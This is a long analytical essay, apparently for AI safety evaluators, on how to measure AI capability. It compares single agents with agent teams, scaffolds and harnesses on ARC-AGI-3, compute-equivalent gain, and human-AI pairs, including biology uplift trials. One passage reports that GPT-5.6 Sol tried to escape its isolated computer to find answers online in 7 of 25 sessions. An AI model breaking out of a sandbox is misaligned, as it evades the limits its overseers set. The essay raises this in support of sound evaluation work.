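The single agent beat every team by at least three points at 1,000 tokens, but three of the teams matched it at 10,000. In those three, several members attempt the whole question. The two teams that still scored lower divide the question into parts, so their members depend more on what others pass on. This fits the argument that messages between agents lose information.

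Most teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela put little weight on this because the models hardly reason at all with so few tokens. A team also makes several calls to the model, and with Gemini it produced more visible reasoning than a single agent under the same nominal limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sequential team scored 65.4% on FRAMES at 100 tokens, against 36.8% for the model alone, and some of that gap probably comes from extra computation that the limit did not prevent.

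The same problem makes the single agent's results at larger budgets more impressive. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue at the 1,000-token limit, the single agent scored 33.1% and the sequential team scored 28.7%, even though the team used about twice as many thinking tokens. The single agent often stopped well short of its limit. When Tran and Kiela asked it to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, its score rose to 35.4%. An evaluator who wants one agent's best performance may therefore have to prompt it to use its budget.

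In this comparison, the team and the agent both answered 265 of the 1,175 questions correctly, while the agent alone was right on another 124 and the team alone on 72. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the agent's. This breadth sometimes turned up a link that the agent had missed, but more often the team drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the agent got right, the team's reasoning included the correct answer but its final answer did not.

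Tran and Kiela then deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3 and the sequential team. When they masked 70% of the words or replaced them with random ones, the team overtook the single agent, as their theory allows. The single agent was still ahead at 30%, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, although its lead shrank. What an agent accumulates over a long job is much more like irrelevant sentences than random words, so the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that teams help by keeping contexts clean.

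*OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* reports a similar result from a small test with simulated Mars rovers. A single model with the complete scenario made somewhat more accurate decisions than a team that divided up telemetry, terrain, risk and planning, though the difference was not statistically significant. The single model was also much faster and used far fewer tokens.

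Tran and Kiela's questions involved no tools, so no agent in the team could look anything up. The experiment therefore tested their argument under conditions where it should hold. Finding out what happens when agents act on the world requires a different kind of study.

### Whether better models outgrow teams

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for the prediction about better models. It is the journal version of the study of 260 configurations, which first appeared as a preprint under another title. The journal's abstract gives the same numbers of configurations, benchmarks and team structures as the revised preprint, and the same measures of fit. The range from 80.8% better to 70% worse, the threshold value discussed below and the error amplification factors are not in that abstract and come from the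 preprint.

The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using a single agent and four kinds of team. All six benchmarks require agents to act, observe the result and adapt. The next table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change when several agents worked separately or under a coordinator.

| Benchmark | One agent | Separate agents | With a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
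| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Across all the benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%. In financial analysis, one member could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third member did necessary work, because looking up a recipe was instant and every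 member could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 results to find out what predicts whether a team will help. In it, the benefit of extra agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*z*

where *z* is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The benefit reaches zero at *z* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that threshold, the regression predicts that adding agents does harm.

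The location of the threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the benefit could reach zero anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, even if the other coefficient were exact. The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, so they are not independent. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that makes the benefit shrink as the single agent improves was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor of how well a system performed, but this mostly means that systems do better on easier tasks.

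The individual results fit the threshold loosely. No team gained much on the three benchmarks where one agent scored above 45%, although agents communicating as equals did 5.6% better on WorkBench. On the three benchmarks where one agent scored below 45%, a coordinator greatly improved the results on one, made no difference on another and substantially worsened them on the third. A low score for one agent is therefore a poor guide to whether a team will help. OpenAI's models also appear to be an exception above the threshold, scoring 46.5% alone on the finance tasks and 79% with a coordinator. The size of that gain is doubtful, because the preprint's figures for the three developers don't average out to its overall figure.

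In the journal version, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". They report that it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 validation cases (94%), each of which paired a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. However, each case used only 20 tasks, and the preprint's regression also included those two benchmarks.

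The full regression explains a modest share of the differences in performance, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373. A simpler version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of how the teams coordinated add very little. The full version is better at ranking, and it picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. It had trouble predicting scores on a benchmark not used to fit it.

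The preprint reports that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, against 4.4 for agents with a coordinator that could check their work. These factors estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination, not how many more answers were wrong. Teams of separate agents failed 63.0% of their tasks, against 53.4% for single agents, or about 1.2 times as many. These teams were also an unusually weak design, since the system joined their outputs together without a vote or any comparison. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect by itself. It did seem to do more harm where the single agent was already good, and this effect survived the correction for having only six benchmarks.

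The findings may not apply to much larger token budgets. The systems used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which would give each member of a team of four about 1,200. The preprint found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and inferred that beyond three or four members, each has too few tokens left to reason with. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens of all kinds. With a budget that large, a team could probably grow much larger before it hit that limit.

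On the other hand, the teams may have had more computation than the single agents. Teams that combined a coordinator with direct communication succeeded about as often as single agents (45.2% against 46.6%), but had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens. If both figures are right, these teams used nearly five times as many tokens in total, even though their reasoning tokens matched, and still failed to beat a single agent. That would strengthen the case for testing a single agent.

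None of this directly shows that teams will become less useful over time. The threshold applies to a score on a particular set of tasks, and people give better models harder tasks. An agent that scores above 45% on today's benchmark may score 20% on the next one. In one of the preprint's comparisons, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while teams of equals using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size. Tran and Kiela ran several generations of Gemini with no limit on thinking tokens. A single agent usually stayed slightly ahead of the sequential team, and both improved with better models.

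Better models could also become better at teamwork, as Claude Mythos 5's high score on the divided-evidence test suggests, but more capable models don't always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, but small incentives to share made them more cooperative. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

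These failures may reflect how developers have built teams so far. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many teams consist of ordinary models with elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will start training agents to cooperate. If they do, experiments with untrained teams will underestimate what later teams can do. The size of the underestimate is much harder to predict, since training would also improve the single agents.

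For a safety evaluator, the average effect of using a team matters less than the largest effect. On the finance tasks, the average score rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator, so the single agent's score was far from an upper bound. The data processing argument does not apply here, because the team members looked up information that was not in the original context.

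### More tokens or more intelligence

In the team that changed Willison's mind, Claude Opus 4 led several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

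Anthropic concluded that agent teams "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Together with the number of tool calls and the choice of model, it explained 95%.

Tokens explained 80% of the variance in a different evaluation from the one that produced the team's 90.2% advantage, and that share depends on how much token use happened to differ between runs. It therefore can't be read as the share of the team's advantage that tokens account for. Anthropic reported that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about fifteen times as many. If that ratio held in the research evaluation, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. The missing result is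 the score of one Opus 4 agent allowed as many tokens as the team.

That agent might not have been able to use the tokens, because its context would have filled up with search results and it would still have had to make its searches in order. Anthropic presents teams as a way to use more tokens on tasks that exceed the limits of a single agent, and on that reading the team's structure makes the extra tokens useful. But in AISI's later cybersecurity tests, the best single agents kept improving up to 50 million tokens, which suggests that one agent can now make use of token budgets that would once have required a team. Anthropic also considered teams a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and gave most coding as an example.

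*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) extends the case to very large numbers of agents. Ramez Naam, a futurist, responds to forecasts that huge numbers of AI agents doing research in parallel will cause an explosive improvement in AI. He argues that more agents mostly add speed, because they can solve many problems at once, but do much less to make harder problems solvable. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop.

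The arithmetic of repeated attempts gives one reason to expect this. If someone can recognise a correct answer, *n* independent attempts with a chance *p* each succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1%, a hundred agents solve the problem 63% of the time and a thousand almost always do. With *p* = 0.0001%, a thousand agents have only about a 0.1% chance. Extra copies therefore help with problems that a model can occasionally solve, until nearly all of those are solved, and barely help with the rest. If some steps must wait for others, extra copies can also speed up the work only to a limit, given by Amdahl's law.

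Naam also cites OpenAI's figures for its own research, in which token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence about parallel agents, because the extra tokens may have gone into designing better experiments or into other work, and a shortage of computer chips could have limited the number of experiments. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his conclusion.

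The obvious counterexample came in September 2026, a month before Naam's article, when OpenAI used thousands of agents to settle whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Researchers had wondered about this for decades, according to Conover's *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026). According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents took 88 hours.

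If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours of agent time, or about a century for one agent running at the same speed. Nobody has run that comparison, so the result can't rule out that using many agents in parallel added only speed. But the difference between four days and a century could determine whether a problem gets solved at all. An evaluator who tested one agent for a week would have had little reason to expect a solution, even if a single agent could in principle have reached it.

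A swarm can also do more than repeat independent attempts. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, compared two groups of agents searching for security flaws in software. In one group, each agent searched a fixed area. In the other, the agents could coordinate, so they concentrated on the areas that looked most promising, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The formula above leaves out this kind of learning, and Anthropic predicts that coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search.

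Finding flaws suits a swarm because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the other agents' work. Anthropic found coordination much harder in larger software projects, where the parts depend on each other and keep changing. A single agent could also build tools and learn from its earlier searches if it had enough time. The comparison with agents confined to fixed areas shows that coordination can help a swarm, but not that the swarm would beat one agent with the same total budget.

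## The view that a model must be measured together with its tools and scaffold

Whether a system uses one agent or many, each agent is a model with software around it, called a scaffold. Many evaluators think that any claim about how capable a model is must specify the scaffold. On this view, the score of a model "alone" is its score with a minimal scaffold.

Much of the recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so a player must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with human testers. Twenty-five of the games are open to anyone, and ARC Prize keeps others private for official scoring.

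### What a scaffold adds

A model takes in text and produces text. The scaffold gives it a tool by describing the tool in the prompt and specifying how to request it. When the model writes a request in that form, the scaffold runs the search or program, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In The Duck, a competition entry by Tufa Labs, a small open model plays ARC-AGI-3 this way, by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). Tools can change what a model is able to do. For example, a model without web access can't look up yesterday's news, even with repeated attempts.

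The scaffold also supplies memory, because a model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the scaffold sends it again. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history of a job outgrows the window, the scaffold can drop the oldest part, or have the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. The scaffold can also let the model keep files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which each agent records the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and scripts it may reuse. Memory makes no difference to a task that fits in the window, but a model may be unable to finish a longer task without it.

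Planning adds less. A scaffold may prompt the model to write a plan before its first action and keep that plan in view, but the model could have written the same plan unprompted, so the scaffold mainly ensures that it does so every time. Checking also adds less when the model only rereads its own work. It adds more when it uses outside evidence, such as the results of running a program's tests or a comparison of a predicted move with what happened.

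Retries are the clearest case of added reliability because, as Naam argues, they help mainly with problems that a model can already solve occasionally. Search over many attempts is harder to classify. Suppose a puzzle requires ten correct choices in a row, and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion tries. If the scaffold can tell after each choice whether it was right, the model needs only about 100 choices on average. Most real feedback is much less informative, but the example shows why a loop that revises partial solutions can reach solutions that plain repetition can't. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, calls such procedures refinement loops. In Frieder's system for an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs separately, and then a "refiner" inspects their solutions and revises the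 answers.

The distinction between ability and reliability also weakens as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time. A checker that catches nine errors in ten improves only the reliability of each step, but over a few thousand steps that can make an otherwise hopeless job feasible.

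### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, or scaffold, which ARC Prize uses to compare developers (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). This harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 100% with a Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compact long conversations.

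Other models show the same kind of gap. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

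Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and slightly behind it in the second. All four models are close to the maximum in the second column, so it is a poor basis for ranking them. But someone who saw only the first column would think that Gemini 4 Argon was far weaker than the others at these games.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the effect of effort depended heavily on the harness. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning off there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of that gain probably came from keeping a better record of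 the game. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best standard run.

OpenAI had found the likely cause in July, when its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also began to discard the oldest moves.

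OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so the contribution of each is unknown. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra, five weeks later, were consistent with this finding.

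新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes a different approach that the developer Jeremy Berman tried in August. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a computer without internet access, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far, with no code written for ARC and no elaborate prompt. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games, completing 24 of the 25 at the first attempt. Its official score was 30.2%. Some of that gap must be due to the choice of games, because Sol also did better on the public ones (13.3% against 7.8%) in ARC Prize's own set-up.

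Berman then ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup, using OpenAI's Codex instead of Anthropic's Claude Code. This gives three results for one model on the same public games.

| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official software, reasoning deleted after each move | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained, long histories compacted | 38.3% |
| Codex with a computer and a log of the game | 73.7% |

The rows come from two different teams, and Berman used slightly lower reasoning effort, so the comparison is less controlled than a proper experiment. Still, these differences are very unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

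### Whether a model has a score of its own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because a common interface lets it compare models from different developers, and because it thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex retain it. A test that deletes the reasoning therefore puts the model in a situation that OpenAI didn't train it for and that doesn't occur in those products.

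Using a common interface doesn't necessarily make a test equal, either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's offered. The comparison with human testers is also uneven, because they did not have to forget their reasoning after every move. A code interpreter would tilt the comparison the other way, since the human testers had none, so ARC Prize treats results from set-ups with one as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

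Since GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has reported both scores and labelled each with its set-up. This is sensible, but in doing so ARC Prize accepts much of the case against a single capability score. Anyone testing a model over more than one step has to decide what the model can see of its past, and no choice is neutral. One could define a model's capability as its best score in any possible scaffold, but nobody could measure that. An average over typical scaffolds would be measurable, but it would change whenever developers' habits changed.

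The view can be overstated, because the model also affects scores when the harness is fixed. When ARC Prize tested different models with its Standard harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, Anthropic's Fable-class models about 20% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 also beat Sol in Berman's much richer harness, by 96.2% to 73.7%, and Sol needed about three times as many actions. Some of a model's advantage evidently carries over from one harness to another. It is still a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses as if only the model had changed. ARC Prize's results table makes this mistake easy, because it lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, and the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both,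 the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 25 points on one benchmark may represent more progress than a gain of 40 on another, so researchers have looked for a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposes measuring enhancements such as tools, scaffolds and better prompts by the amount of extra training that would have the same effect.

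Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation *C* scores *p*, and the enhancement raises its score to *p\**. Let *C′* be the computation needed to train a model of the same family that scores *p\** without the enhancement. Then

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

In an experiment published in 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) write 100 solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems. A second model, trained as a verifier, picked the most promising solution to each. This did slightly better than a model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, and the two models had read about the same amount of text. Sampling and verification therefore improved results about as much as using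 29 times (175/6) as much computation to train the model.

This is a lower bound, because the small model with its verifier beat the large one, so matching it might have taken an even larger model. Davidson and colleagues note that the available data often allow only such a bound. The ratio also leaves out the computation needed to run the system. Writing and checking 100 solutions with 6-billion-parameter models takes about seven times as much computation per question as a single answer from the large model, so part of the apparent gain comes from moving computation from training to use.

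Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. They warned that these estimates depend on the model's family and scale, and that gains from enhancements and from further training may interact in complicated ways.

The ARC-AGI-3 results bear out that warning. They are hard to convert into compute-equivalent gains, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used in training, and the benchmark can't measure any improvement beyond a score of 100%. But the gains from scaffolds can be roughly compared with the gains between successive models. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI's progress from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 raised Astra's score in the Standard harness by 7.6 points, while the adapter had raised GPT-6 Astra's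 by 37. Over the previous two months, the new model made the larger difference. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 55 points in the Standard harness, while OpenAI's two settings had added 25 to Sol's score on easier games. An evaluator therefore can't account for a scaffold by adding a fixed number of points to a model's score.

Frieder's results suggest that the value may not be traceable to particular components either. The system reached 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard with an open model small enough, after compression, to run on one graphics card for nine hours. Frieder credits many complementary choices of design, inference and training and concludes that there is "no silver bullet". Some of those choices changed the model itself, since one submission for each test used weights that had been trained further, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the results.

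### What a safety test can bound

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and its official ARC-AGI-3 score was 30.2%. Berman's result appeared within three weeks. A week later, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system, AVO, had taken the same model from a 30% baseline to 100%. If a high score at unfamiliar games had been a reason to withhold a model, the official score would have cleared Opus 5 for release, and that score would have been out of date within a month even though the model had not changed.

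A model's highest score across the scaffolds an evaluator tried can't exceed its highest score across all possible scaffolds, including those nobody has written yet. The test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do, but a developer deciding whether to release it needs an upper bound. OpenAI's assurance to METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could cover OpenAI's own methods, but not what outsiders such as Berman or NVIDIA might build later.

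A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can retest it when a better scaffold appears and restrict access if the result is alarming. Once the developer has published the weights, it can no longer restrict access. Frieder's result is therefore more worrying than its score alone suggests, because it shows how much determined engineering can improve an open model's performance on modest hardware.

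Another response is to leave a safety margin. An evaluator might, for example, accept a model only if one trained with ten times the computation would also be safe. Compute-equivalent gain expresses this margin in a unit that developers can plan around. But evaluators have to base the size of the margin on past enhancements, and the jump from 30% to nearly 100% shows that a modest margin could be far too small. That jump may exaggerate the danger in other fields, because games with fixed rules and instant feedback probably suit scaffolds better than, say, laboratory biology does. Still, there is little reason to assume the effect is confined to games, since AISI's cybersecurity tests showed large gains from a bigger token budget alone.

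The case of Opus 5 is encouraging in one respect, because an evaluator could easily have tried Berman's scaffold before release. It was a plain computer with a log, and his whole run of 25 games cost $540. Evaluators would find it harder to test scaffolds that take months of specialised work, or designs with several agents, which further multiply the possible setups.

Scaffolds also affect whether a test can reveal bad behaviour. In 7 of Berman's 25 sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break out of the isolated computer to look for answers on the internet, while Opus 5 never did. A model that can only submit game moves cannot try this, so a thin scaffold could make it look better behaved than it is. ARC Prize saw no such attempts when it gave GPT-6 Astra a computer for running code.

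### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

The problem may shrink if models are learning to do what scaffolds used to do for them. 新智元 argues this strongly in an article whose title calls scaffolds a rope that ties the model down. In Berman's test, Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, nearly 12,700 lines of code in total. It wrote a parser for every game, a search function for 23 of them and a working simulator for nine, all without being prompted to. A year earlier, people would have had to build such tools into the scaffold.

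GPT-6 Astra did much the same when ARC Prize gave it a computer. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for navigation, then added others for combat and the patrols' movements, and finally one to compare its predictions with what it observed. Even in the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation to track the game in its notes.

The scores partly support the argument. In the Standard harness, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% with GPT-5.5 to 70.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the adapter's advantage fell from 37 points to 30 between the last two versions of Astra. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with multi-agent scaffolds. Extra agents tended to help less where a single agent already did well, though the evidence for this was fragile.

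But the gap in points is a misleading measure of how much a model needs its scaffold. A very weak model gains little from a computer because it can't write useful programs, and a model that scores 95% without help can gain at most five points. We should expect the largest gaps for models between these extremes, as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in the summer of 2026. Astra's gap may be shrinking only because its scores are nearing the test's maximum, and a harder test could widen it again. ARC Prize plans to release one, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

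Newer models seem to need fewer of the strategies, prompts and tools that people design for a particular kind of task. They still depend on the scaffold for resources they can't create from inside a text window, such as a machine to run code on and a record of their own past reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, still lost 30 points when the scaffold withheld part of its memory. Better models can also do more with the same resources. Evaluators can therefore worry less about elaborate scaffolds than they did in 2023, but it has become more important to give the model a good memory, a computer and enough time.

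## The view that people and AI working together are the system to measure

A scaffold gives a model memory, tools and time. In everyday use, a person usually also picks the task, rephrases requests that went badly and decides what to do with the answer. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to test the person and the model together. They argue that most of AI's consequences come through the people who use it, and that neither the person's score nor the model's alone predicts what the two will achieve together.

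Safety researchers already accept part of this view. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon are about a person and a model together. The case is weaker for ordinary work. The paper cites Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, which classified 52% of tasks as ones in which the AI supports a person's work, but that leaves nearly half closer to delegation.

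The claim about scores has better support. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied people working with two models. On the same questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 71% alone and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%. The 32-point gap shrank to about six points when people worked with the models. People averaged 55.5% by themselves, and working with Llama raised their scores by about 16 points, even though Llama alone scored lower than they did.

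### Helping the person and beating both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two effects in such pairs that are easy to confuse. Human augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it. Human-AI synergy means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which is the strict form of strong synergy for a group of two. A firm that must keep a person in the job needs to know about augmentation, but if it could also let the AI do the job alone, it needs to know about synergy.

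Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (0.07 to 0.39).

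Two tasks from one of these experiments show how both results can be true. The last column is the any-member baseline, calculated assuming that the person and the AI make mistakes independently.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

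The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, and participants used the same interface. They did better with the AI than without it in both tasks, but on the hotel reviews they would have done even better by accepting every one of the AI's suggestions.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision, so the result depended on whether the person could tell when the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is right, unlike people who do little better than a coin toss. The wider data fit that explanation. Pairs scored 0.46 above the better of the two when the person was stronger, and 0.54 below when the AI was stronger.

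The kind of task made a reliable difference to the results, but showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its suggestion did not. Pairs lost 0.27 when they chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance, which is the usual way to organise a team whose members have different strengths.

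If the pattern holds generally, it is bad news for human-AI teams, because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2023. But about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, and few of the systems resembled today's chatbots. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that one party can't attempt alone, and a pair might be most useful on those.

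### Conversation with stronger models

Riedl and Weidmann's 667 participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of the two models. The pairs with GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o alone. Under the older pattern they would have scored lower, because GPT-4o was better than the average person.

The back-and-forth may explain the difference. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older dataset in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. These pairs did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. They also captured only 21% to 38% of the gain available from always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's. In the conversations, people improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself. But the two datasets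 also used different tasks, so this is only suggestive.

The conversations also made some answers worse. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people working with GPT-4o went from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of tasks and from right to wrong on about 9%. With Llama the figures were 25% and 12%, so about a third of these changes were from right to wrong.

GPT-4o is also far behind current models. A person has far less to correct when a model gets 99% of the questions right than when it gets 71% right. *CentaurEval* (2025) tests work where people still add something, using coding problems that require collaboration and a study with 45 participants. It found that the models of the time fell short of human developers in higher-order reasoning. Because the benchmark's problems were chosen to require collaboration, it can't show how common such problems are in ordinary programming, and the selection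 will need updating as models improve.

### Trials with novices

For a safety evaluator, the most important pairing is a person with little expertise and a model that could give them dangerous abilities. Researchers call the improvement such people get from a model "uplift", and two studies from February 2026 measured it in biology.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight computer-based benchmarks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. In many cases, though, the models scored higher alone than the novices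 did with them, which is augmentation without synergy, as in the hotel reviews.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models or the internet only, on five tasks relevant to making a virus. The investigators did not know who was in which group. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this measure. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

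Kulveit and colleagues warn that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks of misuse. In these studies, testing the AI alone would have overestimated them. In the computer tasks, novices did not get the full performance the models were capable of. In the laboratory, where success also depends on manual skill, the models' good answers to biology questions did not give participants a clear advantage. Experts might get much more out of the same models, but neither study tested that.

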